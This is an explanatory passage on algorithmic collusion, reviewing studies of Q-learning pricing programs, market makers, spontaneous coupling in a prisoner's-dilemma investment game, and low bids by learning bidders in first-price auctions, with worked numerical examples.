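Programs that learn together in a simulation may charge less when they meet unfamiliar rivals. In another experiment, Asker and colleagues trained pairs of programs with memory and a δ of 0.95, then matched programs from different pairs for 10,000 periods. The competitive price was 2 or 2.57. Asynchronous programs averaged 9.08 with their training partners but only about 4.7 with new ones. Synchronous programs averaged 3.91 with their training partners and about 3.1 with new ones. When asynchronous programs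 kept learning after the switch, they averaged 6.29 in the market they had trained for and 4.76 when demand had changed. Prices against new rivals stayed above the competitive level, but the final prices from joint training overstated how high they would be.

### How prices lock in when testing ends

The values a program holds when it stops testing determine what it charges next. Chica and colleagues study this step for asynchronous Q-learners that remember both sellers' last prices. During a testing phase, each program picks its price at random, and prices with higher values are more likely to be picked. After that, it always charges the price with the highest value.

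They prove that all sellers charge a given high price for ever if two conditions hold when testing ends:

- The high price has the highest value, both after the prices of the last test period and after a period in which everyone charged the high price.
- After a period in which everyone charged the high price, no other price has a value above π / (1 − δ), which is what earning the high-price profit π for ever is worth.

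In the example market with δ = 0.95, the limit in the second condition is 0.192 / 0.05, or 3.84. Both conditions concern the values the programs have learned, so they can hold even when undercutting would be profitable. Once prices lock in, no program undercuts, so the learned value of undercutting never changes.

Chica and colleagues then calculate a minimum probability that learning leads to this outcome. All values start at zero, so no price has an initial advantage. They consider the case in which every seller happens to draw the high price in every test period. Its value grows while the value of undercutting stays at zero. For n identical sellers, m + 1 prices and K test periods, the probability of lock-in is at least the product, over t = 1 to K, of

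[1 / (1 + m × e^(−yₜ/τₜ))]ⁿ,

where τₜ controls how random the draws are and yₜ is a lower limit on the value of the high price by period t. In the first two periods yₜ is zero, so each seller has a chance of 1 in m + 1 of drawing the high price. This limits the bound to 1/16 for two sellers with two prices, and to about 1 in 50,000 with the 15 prices that Calvano and colleagues used. For the two-price market, with a learning rate of 0.1, δ = 0.95, τ = 0.05 and ten test periods, the formula gives about 0.2 percent.

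The bound proves that lock-in is possible but does not estimate how often it happens, because it counts only one of the many sequences of tests that could lead to it. The same argument applies to the competitive price if that price earns a positive profit, as 0.4 does in the example. Identical programs in the same market can therefore end at either price, depending on their random draws. Michael Rothschild identified a version of this problem in 1974, when he showed that even a lone seller that experiments optimally may settle on the wrong price.

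Starting values can also cause lock-in. Random starting values may favour the high price so strongly that testing cannot reverse the ranking. The proof of this result requires the learning rates over the whole testing phase to add up to less than a quarter. At a learning rate of 0.1, that allows only two test periods, so the result covers programs that learn almost nothing from their tests.

None of these lock-in results requires punishment. Chica and colleagues separately describe sets of values that would make programs punish a price cut. If the competitive price has the highest value after every deviation, the programs follow a grim trigger. With other values, they climb back to the high price in steps. Both cases assume the programs have learned these values, which they have not in the all-zero case above, where they have no experience of most situations. A program could also charge the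 high price whatever happened last period, but a rival could then undercut it without penalty, so this is not an equilibrium unless the high price is itself competitive.

How long the programs test prices affects which explanation is more plausible. If the testing phase is short, undercutting may have a low value because no program has tried it. After a long phase, the programs have revised that value many times, and it may be low because rivals retaliated, as they did in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues.

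### Market makers and traders who give up after losses

In financial markets, a program can abandon a good action after chance losses and never discover that it underestimated that action. *Q-Learning and Algorithmic Market Making* (Guarino, Jehiel and Symons-Hicks, 2025) studies market makers, firms that post an ask price at which they sell an asset and a bid price at which they buy it. The asset is worth 102 or 98 with equal probability. Thirty percent of customers know which, and the rest buy or sell at random. A purchase therefore makes it more likely that the asset is worth 102, and the expected value given a purchase is 0.3 × 102 + 0.7 × 100, or 100.6. This is the competitive ask price, and the competitive bid is 99.4.

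Over 1,000 runs of a million periods, two Q-learning programs that updated only the quotes they had chosen ended with an average ask of 102 and an average bid of 98. A market maker that sells at 101 gains 3 if the asset is worth 98 and loses 1 if it is worth 102. After enough losses in a row, the program's estimate of that quote's value becomes negative. An ask of 102 or more can never lose money, so the program switches to one and stops using 101. Guarino and colleagues prove that programs with a constant learning rate that never try quotes at random eventually abandon every quote that can lose money.

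Slower learning and continued experimentation helped only partly. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the average ask to 101.76, and choosing prices at random in at least half of all periods reduced it to 100.92. The mistake can also hurt the firm that makes it. Against a market maker with fixed quotes of 101 and 99, the program stopped trading, although it could have made steady profits by undercutting slightly.

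Guarino and colleagues then let the programs see the best quotes in the market and assume that a customer who bought at one price would also have bought at a lower one. The average quotes became 100.69 and 99.31, close to the competitive ones. With this rule, unlike the one based only on downward-sloping demand, the programs can learn that undercutting is profitable. When a market maker loses a sale to a rival with the same quote, it updates its own lower quotes as if they had won that sale.

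Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, find a similar bias among simulated traders with private information about an asset's value. Trading aggressively moves the price and reduces the profits of all informed traders, so they earn more together if each holds back. After a bad random draw, a program may drop an aggressive strategy and never correct its low estimate of the strategy's profit. After a good draw, the program keeps using the strategy, and the luck averages out. Aggressive strategies have more variable profits, so programs are more likely to drop them.

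Dou and colleagues also find real punishment, but in markets where prices reveal enough about other traders' behaviour. There, programs learn to trade cautiously and to switch to aggressive trading after a large price movement. More noise weakens this arrangement because it hides what others did, and strengthens the learning bias because bad draws become larger. But more noise meant lower prices for the UCB sellers that Hansen and colleagues simulated. Dou and colleagues report that in the noisy markets, changing the weight on future profits had little effect, whereas a higher learning rate increased the traders' joint profits.

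## How do the errors of independent Q-learners come to move together?

A Q-learner that updates only the action it took can hold a wrong value for an action it seldom takes. When two such learners compete, each one's payoff depends on what both do, so both tend to make the same mistake at the same time. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call this link between the learners' values spontaneous coupling. These Q-learners test prices at random and independently, unlike UCB sellers, which become linked because their price tests coincide. The Q-learners can also keep returning to high prices while still testing, whereas the lock-in that Chica and colleagues studied sets in after testing ends.

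### An investment game

Alice and Bob each receive two dollars per period and let a program decide whether to invest the money in a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and Alice and Bob split it equally, even if only one of them invested. Anyone who does not invest also keeps their two dollars.

| Own choice | Other's choice | Own payoff | Own payoff at g = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
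| Invest | Invest | 2g | 3.6 |
| Keep | Invest | 2 + g | 3.8 |
| Invest | Keep | g | 1.8 |
| Keep | Keep | 2 | 2.0 |

A player earns 2 − g more by keeping the money than by investing it, whatever the other player does, but both earn more if both invest than if neither does. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, like the two-price market. Investing (cooperating) corresponds to charging the high price, and keeping the money (defecting) to charging the low one. A larger g makes joint cooperation more profitable and reduces the gain from defecting.

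Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two Q-learners with no memory of past play, a learning rate of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9. Each program chose at random in 10 percent of periods (ε = 0.1). Half of those choices fell on the action with the higher Q-value, so it took the other action in 5 percent of periods. All Q-values started above any possible payoff in the game. For each of 11 levels of g, the researchers ran 100 simulations of 100,000 periods.

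The programs learned to defect together only when g was low. When g was higher, they cooperated most of the time but defected together for short periods at irregular intervals.

### One cycle, step by step

Suppose g is 1.8 and both programs currently favour cooperating. Suppose also that the programs ignore future payoffs, which keeps the values in dollars per period. The table shows each program's values after each period.

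| Period | Actions | Alice: cooperate | Alice: defect | Bob: cooperate | Bob: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3.500 | 3.490 | 3.500 | 3.470 |
| 1 | Alice's program defects as a random test, Bob's cooperates | 3.500 | 3.506 | 3.415 | 3.470 |
| 2 | Both defect | 3.500 | 3.430 | 3.415 | 3.397 |
| 3 | Both cooperate | 3.505 | 3.430 | 3.424 | 3.397 |

In period 1, Alice's program earns 3.8 from its test, which lifts its value for defecting just above its value for cooperating. Bob's program earns only 1.8, so its value for cooperating drops below its value for defecting. Both programs therefore defect in period 2. They earn 2 each, far less than expected, and their values for defecting fall. Their values for cooperating stay the same because neither program cooperated in that period. Both return to cooperating in period 3.

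Alice's program makes its crucial mistake in period 2. It still values cooperating at 3.5, based on periods when Bob's program cooperated too. Cooperating in period 2 would have earned 1.8 and lowered that value to 3.415. But the program tries its less favoured action in only one period in 20, and joint defection usually ends before it cooperates again. When it does, Bob's program is cooperating too, so the old value looks right.

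Most cycles take longer than this one, because a program often has to test defection several times before its estimate of defection's value catches up. In the conference version of the paper, Banchio and Mantegazza explain the timing by how far each payoff differs from the program's estimate. A lone defector gains 2 − g, or 0.2 in this example, while the other player loses g, or 1.8. Joint defection then leaves each player worse off than joint cooperation did, by 2g − 2, or 1.6. As g rises, defection therefore starts less often, spreads faster and ends sooner.

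Programs without memory can neither punish nor be deterred, though their cycle looks like punishment to an outsider. One program defects, the other does the same in the next period, and after a spell of low payoffs both cooperate again. Banchio and Mantegazza compare this to the price wars in a 1984 model by Green and Porter, in which cartel members cut prices for a while after an unexplained fall in demand. Here, though, Bob's program switches because cooperating has just earned it 1.8, and Alice's will defect again as soon as its value for defecting exceeds its value for cooperating.

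### The continuous-time model

Random tests make the cycles irregular and hard to analyse period by period. Banchio and Mantegazza therefore imagine that the programs update n times as often and that each update is only 1/n as large. As n grows, the randomness averages out, and the values follow a smooth path whose speed equals the average update. If W(a) is a program's value for action a, then

speed of change of W(a) = α × P(a) × [average payoff of a + δ × highest W − W(a)],

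where α is the learning rate, δ is the discount factor and P(a) is the probability that the program takes action a. With ε = 0.1, P(a) is 0.95 for the favoured action and 0.05 for the other. For the same error, the favoured action's value therefore moves 19 times as fast.

The value of defecting catches up with that of cooperating while cooperating has the higher value in both programs, then falls relative to cooperating once defecting has the higher value in both. In the smooth version, the two values meet and stay equal, so the cycles shrink to a single point, where the programs divide their time between the two actions in the proportions that hold both values steady.

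If both programs start with the same values, this resting point exists only when

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g).

The last column of the table gives the model's predicted share of time that the programs favour cooperating when ε is 0.1.

| g | Gain from defecting | Limit on ε | Share of time favouring cooperation at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.095 | 0% |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 86% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 97% |
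| 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 99% |

At ε = 0.1, cooperation can persist once g exceeds about 1.105, where the predicted share starts at one half. Banchio and Mantegazza report that the shares in their simulations were close to the formula's predictions. When ε is at or above the limit, both programs end up favouring defection, because they try cooperating often enough during joint defection to learn how low its payoff is. A larger g raises the limit because the gain from defecting is smaller and takes more tests to detect. At g = 1.8, a program would have to choose at random in two thirds of all periods to reach the limit, far more than the 10 percent or less that is usual in such studies.

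The same calculation for the two-price example market gives a limit of 0.18, the same as for the game with g = 1.2. In both games, the gain from joint cooperation over joint defection is a fifth of the gap between the best and worst payoffs. Sellers that choose at random in 10 percent of periods could therefore charge 0.8 most of the time, even though charging 0.4 always earns more.

Below the limit, the starting values also matter. Programs that start with a low value for cooperating may settle on joint defection and stay there. Banchio and Mantegazza tested this at g = 1.8 with 50 runs for each of many pairs of starting values. The programs cooperated more than half the time in every run where the model predicted cooperation, and in some of the runs where it predicted defection.

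### Limits of the proof

The formula assumes that both programs start with the same values and stay identical. In a real run, the first random test by one program breaks this symmetry. Without the symmetry, the smooth model has four values to track instead of two, and it behaves chaotically. The distance between two paths that started at almost the same point grew by about 20 orders of magnitude. The cycles no longer shrink to a resting point, although in one path that Banchio and Mantegazza plotted, the values of cooperating and defecting were nearly equal for both programs more than 90 percent of the time. The evidence for coupling between learners that differ therefore comes from simulations.

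Other simulations suggest that the formula predicts coupling too readily at low g. Conjeaud (2026, *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*) detected no coupling below g = 1.4 for any pair of exploration rates on a grid from 0 to 1. Conjeaud suggests that the detection method may partly explain this. The learning rate may also matter. It was 0.1, twice the rate in the original simulations, and larger updates follow the smooth model less closely.

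The outcome may be different again in the very long run. Moriyama, Nakase and colleagues (2017), in *The resilience of cooperation in a dilemma game played by reinforcement learning agents*, gave a condition on payoffs and learning parameters that helps memoryless Q-learners cooperate. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, analysed the limit in which learners explore enough and then stop experimenting, and derived a formula that predicts from the learning rate and the payoffs whether they will cooperate. According to Conjeaud's summary, cooperation remains possible under logit exploration, in which a learner chooses an action more often the higher its value is, but only joint defection survives under epsilon-greedy exploration. Xu and Zhao proved a similar result for a wider class of games.

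These proofs are consistent with the simulated cycles because they describe where learners spend nearly all their time when tests are extremely rare and time is unlimited. With updates of ordinary size, an unlucky run of tests can eventually push two cooperating learners into lasting defection. The continuous-time model rules this out because it makes every update tiny. The proofs don't establish how long learners take to reach lasting defection, and 100,000 periods were often too few.

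### Equal learning rates as a cure

Coupling depends on the two values changing at different speeds. Suppose instead that both programs update synchronously, revising both values every period. In the investment game at g = 1.8, defecting earns 0.2 more than cooperating whatever the other player does. With a learning rate of 0.05, the value of defecting minus the value of cooperating moves 5 percent of the remaining distance to 0.2 each period. In the worked example, this difference starts at −0.01 for Alice's program and −0.03 for Bob's. It turns positive after one period for Alice and after three for Bob, and both programs defect from then on.

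Banchio and Mantegazza study a broad class of algorithms that keep one estimate per action and raise it after good results. They prove that such an algorithm learns to favour the dominant action if it revises the estimates of all its actions at the same rate. The dominant action is the one that pays at least as much as any other whatever the rivals do. When its estimate equals another action's, it rises faster or falls more slowly, so the other action cannot overtake it. If its estimate starts lower, it catches up. The rivals may use different algorithms, as long as they take each of their actions with some minimum probability. Even this condition is unnecessary if the dominant action is strictly better in every case.

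Most pricing problems have no dominant price, because the best price depends on what rivals charge. A second theorem covers many of these cases. If all the programs learn at the same rate and explore only a little, they discard inferior prices in steps, much as the mean-based sellers in Bichler and colleagues' theorem do. If only one price remains, it is the competitive price.

Synchronous updating updates the values of all actions at the same rate, but it requires data that many sellers lack. Inverse probability weighting, which Exp3 uses to compensate for testing some actions rarely, requires only the seller's own results. But with a learning rate of 0.05, a single test of an action that the program takes in 5 percent of periods would completely replace the old value. Avoiding such large jumps requires a much lower learning rate, which makes the program slower to adapt.

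Using a plain average of all past results also brings the rates close to equal over time, because a new result moves an average more when the average covers few trials. This is probably why the epsilon-greedy sellers simulated by Hansen and colleagues, which kept such averages, ended near the competitive price. Q-learners with a constant learning rate give the latest result the same weight no matter how rarely they have taken the action.

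### High prices and divided markets

Banchio and Mantegazza apply the model to two firms that sell the same product and can each charge 0.5 or 2. Production costs nothing, customers buy 3 minus the lower price, and firms with equal prices split the sales. Each firm earns 1 if both charge 2 and 0.625 if both charge 0.5. If one firm undercuts the other, it earns 1.25 and its rival earns nothing.

If the programs update only the value of the price they charged, they can settle at either price, depending on their starting values. If they update the values of both prices, the only resting point has a value of 0.625 for the low price and zero for the high one. The second theorem extends this result to the 100-price market that Asker and colleagues simulated, where programs with equal learning rates and little exploration can end only at one of the two competitive prices.

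Coupling can also lead firms to stay out of each other's markets. In another simulation, two advertisers bid for ad space next to searches for three keywords: their two brand names and a neutral term. A user who sees an ad clicks on it with probability 1 if they searched for that advertiser's brand, 0.6 if they searched for the neutral term and 0.2 if they searched for the rival's brand. A click is worth a random amount between 1 and 2. The highest bidder for a keyword wins and pays the second-highest bid per click, or 1 if nobody else bids. The programs choose only which keywords to bid on, and their bids always equal the value of a click.

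Bidding on all three keywords is the dominant strategy, and each advertiser earns 0.3 per round if both do it. If neither bids on the other's brand, both earn 0.6. In 18 of 50 runs, the programs learned to divide the market this way, while in more than half they learned to bid on everything. The division broke down from time to time, when one program learned that bidding on the rival's brand paid slightly more. The rival's payoff then collapsed, and both programs bid on everything for a while before returning to the division.

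This market is prone to coupling because an advertiser who bids on the rival's brand gains much less than the rival loses. The advertiser earns an extra 0.2 × 1/6, or about $0.03, while the rival loses a third of a dollar, ten times as much. In the investment game at g = 1.8, a lone defector gains 0.2 and the other player loses 1.8, nine times as much.

The auction operator could supply the missing information by telling each advertiser, after every round, what its other choices would have won and cost. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that in auctions where honest bidding is the dominant strategy, this feedback lets learners find that strategy and reveals no more about rivals than necessary.

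### When owners choose how much to explore

So far, both programs have had the same fixed exploration rate. Conjeaud lets two owners each choose a rate for their own Q-learner before the programs start. Each owner receives their program's long-run average payoff. Conjeaud proves that both owners still earn more than the competitive payoff in every equilibrium without randomized choices. The theorem covers the prisoner's dilemma and price competition on a grid between the competitive and monopoly prices, among other games.

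The proof shows that an owner can always beat the competitive payoff by choosing a program that never explores. A rival that explores will eventually take the competitive action many times in a row. The non-exploring program's value estimates for its other actions then fall so low that it plays the competitive action forever. The rival learns to do the same but keeps exploring, which lowers its own payoff. If neither program explores, both earn at least the competitive payoff, and from some starting values they settle permanently on full cooperation. An owner earning no more than the competitive payoff would therefore switch to a program that never explores, so that outcome can't be an equilibrium.

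The theorem does not establish how much more the owners earn, and it may be very little. In the example market, suppose one seller never explores and its rival chooses at random in 10 percent of periods. Once both favour 0.4, the rival still charges 0.8 in 5 percent of periods. The first seller then earns 0.149 on average and the rival 0.137, compared with 0.144 under competition, a difference customers would hardly notice.

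Conjeaud simulated a market with 15 prices and found two equilibria in how much owners would let their programs explore. In one, neither program explored, and in the other, both explored more than would have maximized their joint profit. A program that explores more discovers sooner that undercutting is profitable, so it spends more time at a low price while its rival still charges a high one. Periods of cooperation then become shorter and rarer, and they disappear if a program explores too much.

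Wu and Zeevi expect a similar contest between sellers that fit demand lines to end at the competitive price, because each seller gains by testing more than its rival. Among Conjeaud's Q-learners, the contest stops before prices fall that far, because an owner whose algorithm explores too much loses the cooperation it was exploiting. Large differences between the two exploration rates also made coupling less likely.

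In a version of the investment game with more players, equilibrium payoffs fell towards the competitive level as the number of players grew. A player in a larger group has less influence on overall cooperation, so it has less to lose by exploring more. When the simulations held the exploration rate at the two-player level, payoffs fell much less.

### Q-learners that remember the last period

A Q-learner with memory can learn a real threat. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that a Q-learner with one period of memory can move from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift. Under this rule, a player cooperates if both players did the same thing last period and defects if they did different things. A lone defection therefore leads to one period of joint defection, after which both cooperate again.

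The simplest version of the proof has no random exploration and starts with both players defecting. The program initially overestimates the value of cooperating after joint defection. As joint defection continues, its estimate for defecting falls below that one, and both players try cooperating. At first they still defect after each period of joint cooperation, so they alternate between joint cooperation and joint defection. This lowers the estimated value of defecting after joint cooperation until it is below that of cooperating. From then on, both cooperate. With random exploration, the program reaches a cooperative rule with high probability if the learning rate and the exploration rate are small enough.

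Win-stay, lose-shift punishes a defection for only one period, so it deters defection only if the discount factor exceeds the gain from defecting divided by the loss from one period of joint defection. At g = 1.8 this ratio is 0.2/1.6, or 0.125, so the condition is easy to meet. In the two-price example market, the gain and the loss are both 0.048, so the discount factor would have to exceed 1. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore cannot be an equilibrium there, but memoryless programs can still become coupled.

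In this proof, both players use the same table of values, so one program acts for both sides. Bertrand and colleagues call this the main limitation of their analysis. They cite simulations in which separate learners also cooperate most of the time but switch between several rules.

Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, study learners that keep separate tables and never stop exploring. Each learner can follow 16 rules, but chance results keep changing the values in its table, so no pair of rules lasts forever. The researchers therefore measure the share of time that learners spend on each pair. They predict whether cooperation will dominate by comparing win-stay, lose-shift with constant defection. For each rule, they calculate how much higher the preferred action's value is than the other action's. The smaller this gap, the more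 easily a few unusual results can reverse the order and make the learner abandon the rule.

Their prediction, a rule of thumb derived from the average path of learning, matched the simulations well, with accuracy scores between 0.85 and 0.95 out of 1. Meylahn and Schäfer prove that, at low learning rates, learners keep returning to every pair of rules in which each rule is a best reply to some rule. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the share of time spent on each pair eventually stabilizes.

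## Why do Q-learning bidders learn low bids in first-price auctions?

Most of the programs described so far set prices for sellers. In an auction, the buyers compete by raising their bids. Low bids are the buyers' version of high prices, because the buyers keep money they would have paid the seller under competition. Websites sell much of their advertising space in automated auctions that last a fraction of a second, and advertisers use programs to bid in them.

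The highest bidder wins in both first-price and second-price auctions, but it pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. A bidder in a second-price auction can bid what the item is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. In a first-price auction, a bidder has to bid less than the item is worth to it to make a profit, and how much less depends on its rivals' bids. Standard theory nevertheless predicts that both formats bring in the same average revenue if each bidder maximises its own profit and the bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution.

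### Two bidders who value the item at 1

*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) tested whether this prediction holds for Q-learners. Two programs compete in repeated auctions for an item that is always worth 1 to each of them. They can bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and a coin toss settles ties. Each program earns an average of 0.025 per auction if both bid 0.95, and nineteen times as much, 0.475, if both bid 0.05.

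In the second-price auction, the only competitive outcome is for both to bid 0.95. In the first-price auction, both bidding 0.90 is also a competitive outcome, because raising one bid to 0.95 would double that bidder's chance of winning but halve the profit from a win.

The programs have no memory and update asynchronously. They start with value estimates for each bid that are above any possible payoff, so they try every bid early on. They also bid at random in 2.5 percent of auctions at first, but this share shrinks so fast that each program makes only about 125 random bids in a million auctions.

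Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 experiments of 1,000,000 auctions for each format. In the second-price auction, the programs always ended up bidding 0.95. In the first-price auction, the final bids averaged 0.24 and varied widely between experiments. The two programs ended each experiment with equal bids, since a program that keeps losing earns nothing and eventually tries a different bid.

The theory of threats would not have predicted this gap. Suppose both bidders bid 0.05 and would switch to 0.95 forever if either one raised its bid. With these 19 bids, the threat works if the discount factor is at least 0.49 in the first-price auction and at least 0.51 in the second-price auction. Taking turns to win is much easier to sustain in the second-price auction, because it requires a discount factor of only about 0.03, compared with 0.63 in the first-price auction. If threats were responsible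 for the low bids, second-price auctions should have had them too. Programs without memory also cannot carry out a threat.

### What separates the two formats

Suppose both programs bid 0.30. Each wins half the time and makes a profit of 0.70 when it wins, so its expected profit is 0.35 per auction. The table shows what one program would earn from other bids if its rival kept bidding 0.30.

| Bid | Profit, first-price | Profit, second-price |
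|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 (tie) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

In the second-price auction, all 13 higher bids double the bidder's profit. In the first-price auction, only the six below 0.65 raise it. A program that explores at random might take longer to find a profitable increase in a first-price auction, or stop exploring before it finds one. To test this, Banchio and Skrzypacz let the programs experiment only with the bids directly above and below their current one. In either format, one of those two bids is profitable. The results hardly changed, so a shortage of profitable bids does not explain the gap between the formats.

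Programs can learn to bid competitively without a dominant strategy, so the second-price auction's dominant strategy of bidding 0.95 may not be what makes learning easier there. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested a range of hybrid auctions, in which the winner pays a weighted average of its own bid and the losing bid. None of the hybrids has a dominant strategy, yet programs always reached the competitive bid when the payment was close to the second-price rule. They reached it less often as the winner's own bid gained weight.

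Programs in second-price auctions might also bid high because they never come across the more profitable low bids. To test this, the researchers started both programs with a bias towards bidding 0.40 and gave them ten times the usual rate of random bids. The second-price bids still rose to the competitive level, while the first-price bids stayed low, though not always at 0.40.

Banchio and Skrzypacz favour an explanation based on what happens when the two bids differ. Suppose one program bids 0.50 and its rival loses at 0.30. The loser has a reason to bid more in both first-price and second-price auctions. In the first-price auction, the winner also has a reason to bid less, because it could win at 0.35 and save 0.15. The two bids can therefore meet again anywhere from 0.35 to 0.50. In the second-price auction, the winner pays 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95, so it has no reason to bid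 less, and the loser must bid at least 0.50 to win anything.

This difference also helps programs in first-price auctions move away from the competitive bid. If one program tries a lower bid for a while, the other gains by lowering its own bid to one step above that. In a second-price auction, the other program already pays the lower price, so it gains nothing by lowering its own bid.

To check this account, the researchers added an artificial downward pull to both formats. A program picked the lowest bid whose value was close to that of its highest-valued bid, with a probability that started at 62 percent and then declined. Second-price auctions then also tended to end below the competitive bid. This test is less conclusive than the other three because it shows that a downward pull is enough to produce low bids, but not that the winner's incentive to shave its bid produces them in an ordinary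 first-price auction. The hybrid auctions provide some further support, since that incentive strengthens gradually as the winner's own bid gains weight, and low bids became more common as it did.

### How the pair returns to a low bid

A tie at 0.30 cannot last forever if the programs keep exploring, because each would eventually learn that 0.35 earns more. Bids stay low because the programs also return to lower bids after raising them. The following example ignores future payoffs, so its values are in profit per auction.

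Alice's and Bob's programs both bid 0.30 and estimate that this bid earns 0.35. After enough random tests, Alice's program learns that a bid of 0.35 earns 0.65, and it switches. Bob's program now loses every auction, so its estimate for 0.30 falls until another bid has a higher estimate. If it tries 0.25, it still loses, but if it tries 0.40, it wins every auction and Alice's program has to search instead. The search ends only when both programs rate the same bid highest.

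Suppose that bid is 0.35. Each program now earns 0.325 on average, less than the 0.35 it earned at 0.30. Alice's program has not bid 0.30 since it switched, so its value for that bid is still 0.35. As its value for bidding 0.35 falls towards 0.325, the program returns to 0.30. Bob's program may do the same, because at a learning rate of 0.05, a single loss at 0.30 lowered its value for that bid only to 0.3325. If both go back at about the same time, they tie at 0.30 again and the cycle restarts. The same kind of outdated estimate produces spontaneous coupling in the investment game.

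Banchio and Skrzypacz observed such cycles when they kept the rate of random bids constant at one in 1,000 and ran the programs for 100 million auctions. In the second-price auction, the programs mostly bid 0.95. In the first-price auction, they moved between several low bids, with short searches between long spells of equal bids. During one spell at 0.20, the values of 0.25 and 0.30 slowly rose above that of 0.20, and after a search the programs settled at 0.30. So the low bids in the main experiment did not arise only because exploration stopped. But one random bid in 1,000 is very little exploration, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, reports that Q-learners competing on price do not reach high prices if they choose at random often enough.

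The programs seldom reached 0.05, the best outcome for both of them. While both are still searching, a bid of 0.05 almost never wins. Against a rival that picks one of the 19 bids at random, it wins about one auction in 38, so the program soon lowers its estimate of that bid's value. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation by adding bids from −0.30 to 0, which can never win. With these bids added, 0.05 wins almost 30 percent of auctions against a random rival, and the programs settled on the lowest winning bids more often.

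### Reserve prices and more competition

An auctioneer can refuse bids below a minimum, called a reserve price. With a reserve of 0.20, first-price bids still ended low. Their distribution looked like the one without a reserve, cut off at 0.20 rather than shifted up by 0.20. Bids below the reserve never won, and they helped the programs find the lowest permitted bid, just as the negative bids had. Second-price bids stayed at the competitive level.

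A third bidder made low bids less common in first-price auctions but did not eliminate them. Some runs ended at a competitive bid of 0.95 when the discount factor was 0.99. None did when it was 0.999, although the average bid was still higher than with two bidders.

Outside competition also raised first-price bids. Banchio and Skrzypacz added a bidder that did not learn and bid a random amount between 0 and 1 in each auction. The competitive bid was still 0.95, and the two learning programs would both bid 0.50 if they cooperated perfectly. They usually ended at 0.60 or 0.65. Each program earns 0.12 per auction at 0.60 and about 0.114 at 0.65, compared with 0.125 at 0.50 and 0.024 at 0.95. The programs therefore kept most of what they could have gained from collusion, although Banchio and Skrzypacz describe the reduction in those gains as significant.

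Finally, they lowered one bidder's value to 0.83. First-price bids stayed low, while second-price bids clustered around 0.83, the most the weaker bidder was willing to pay.

### Telling bidders the lowest winning bid

In the simulations so far, a program learns only the result of its own bid. If the auctioneer also announces the lowest bid that would have won, the program can update synchronously. In 500 simulations with this information, the first-price programs ended close to the competitive level.

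When the two programs tie at 0.30, each now learns after a single auction that 0.35 would have earned 0.65, and it soon raises its bid. Once both bid 0.35, a bid of 0.30 would lose, so each program credits it with zero profit in every auction. Its value for 0.30 falls quickly, and it no longer favors that bid. It also learns that 0.40 would have earned 0.60, and both programs climb one step at a time until they are near the top. A random low bid occasionally brings both down for a while before they climb again.

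Google adopted this kind of disclosure in 2019, when it switched its Ad Manager display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price and began telling buyers the "minimum bid price to win" after each auction. The simulations suggest that this would make bidding more competitive, but they don't show that Google intended this. The information also helps bidders estimate how much a higher bid would improve their chance of winning.

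The benefit depends on how bidders use the information. A program with memory could use the announced bids to detect when a rival breaks a pattern of low bids, and then punish that rival. Banchio and Skrzypacz, in *Market Design for AI Algorithms*, describe simulations by Decarolis and colleagues in which bidders remembered past play, and some used neural networks instead of Q-learning. When these bidders received more detailed information, they tended to earn more and the auctioneer less. The simulations covered two other auction formats, used to sell several advertising positions at once, so they give reason for caution about disclosure in general but don't directly test Google's rule.

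### Do other bidding programs behave the same way?

*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, Rawat (2026) makes a similar criticism of the auction research and compares several kinds of bidding program. In each set of simulations, Rawat varies many settings at once, such as the number of bidders, the reserve price and the rate of exploration, then uses a regression to estimate each one's effect on revenue.

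The programs in the table's middle three rows receive a random signal before each auction. A bidder's value for the item depends on its own signal and, in some runs, on its rivals' signals. LinUCB and Thompson sampling use the signal to predict what each bid will earn. LinUCB adds a bonus for uncertainty, as UCB does.

| Bidding program | Value of the item | Revenue per auction, first-price | Revenue per auction, second-price | Difference |
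|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Always 1 | 0.819 | 0.813 | +0.8% |
| Q-learning | Depends on signals | 0.432 | 0.486 | −11.0% |
| LinUCB | Depends on signals | 0.411 | 0.507 | −19.0% |
| Thompson sampling | Depends on signals | 0.486 | 0.532 | −8.7% |
| Budget pacing, gradual rule | Random, own value only | 4.44 | 4.07 | +9.0% |
| Budget pacing, feedback controller | Random, own value only | 4.11 | 3.19 | +28.7% |

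In the top row, which covers Q-learners with a fixed value, the case that Banchio and Skrzypacz studied, the two formats brought in nearly the same revenue. Averaging over different settings explains only part of the disagreement with their result. Half of Rawat's 1,024 runs had a reserve price of 0.50, which rules out bids near 0.24, and half had four bidders instead of two. But the difference is small even in the combination closest to the original experiment (two bidders, asynchronous updating and a discount factor of 0.95), where Rawat's coefficients imply that first-price revenue was only about 0.02 lower.

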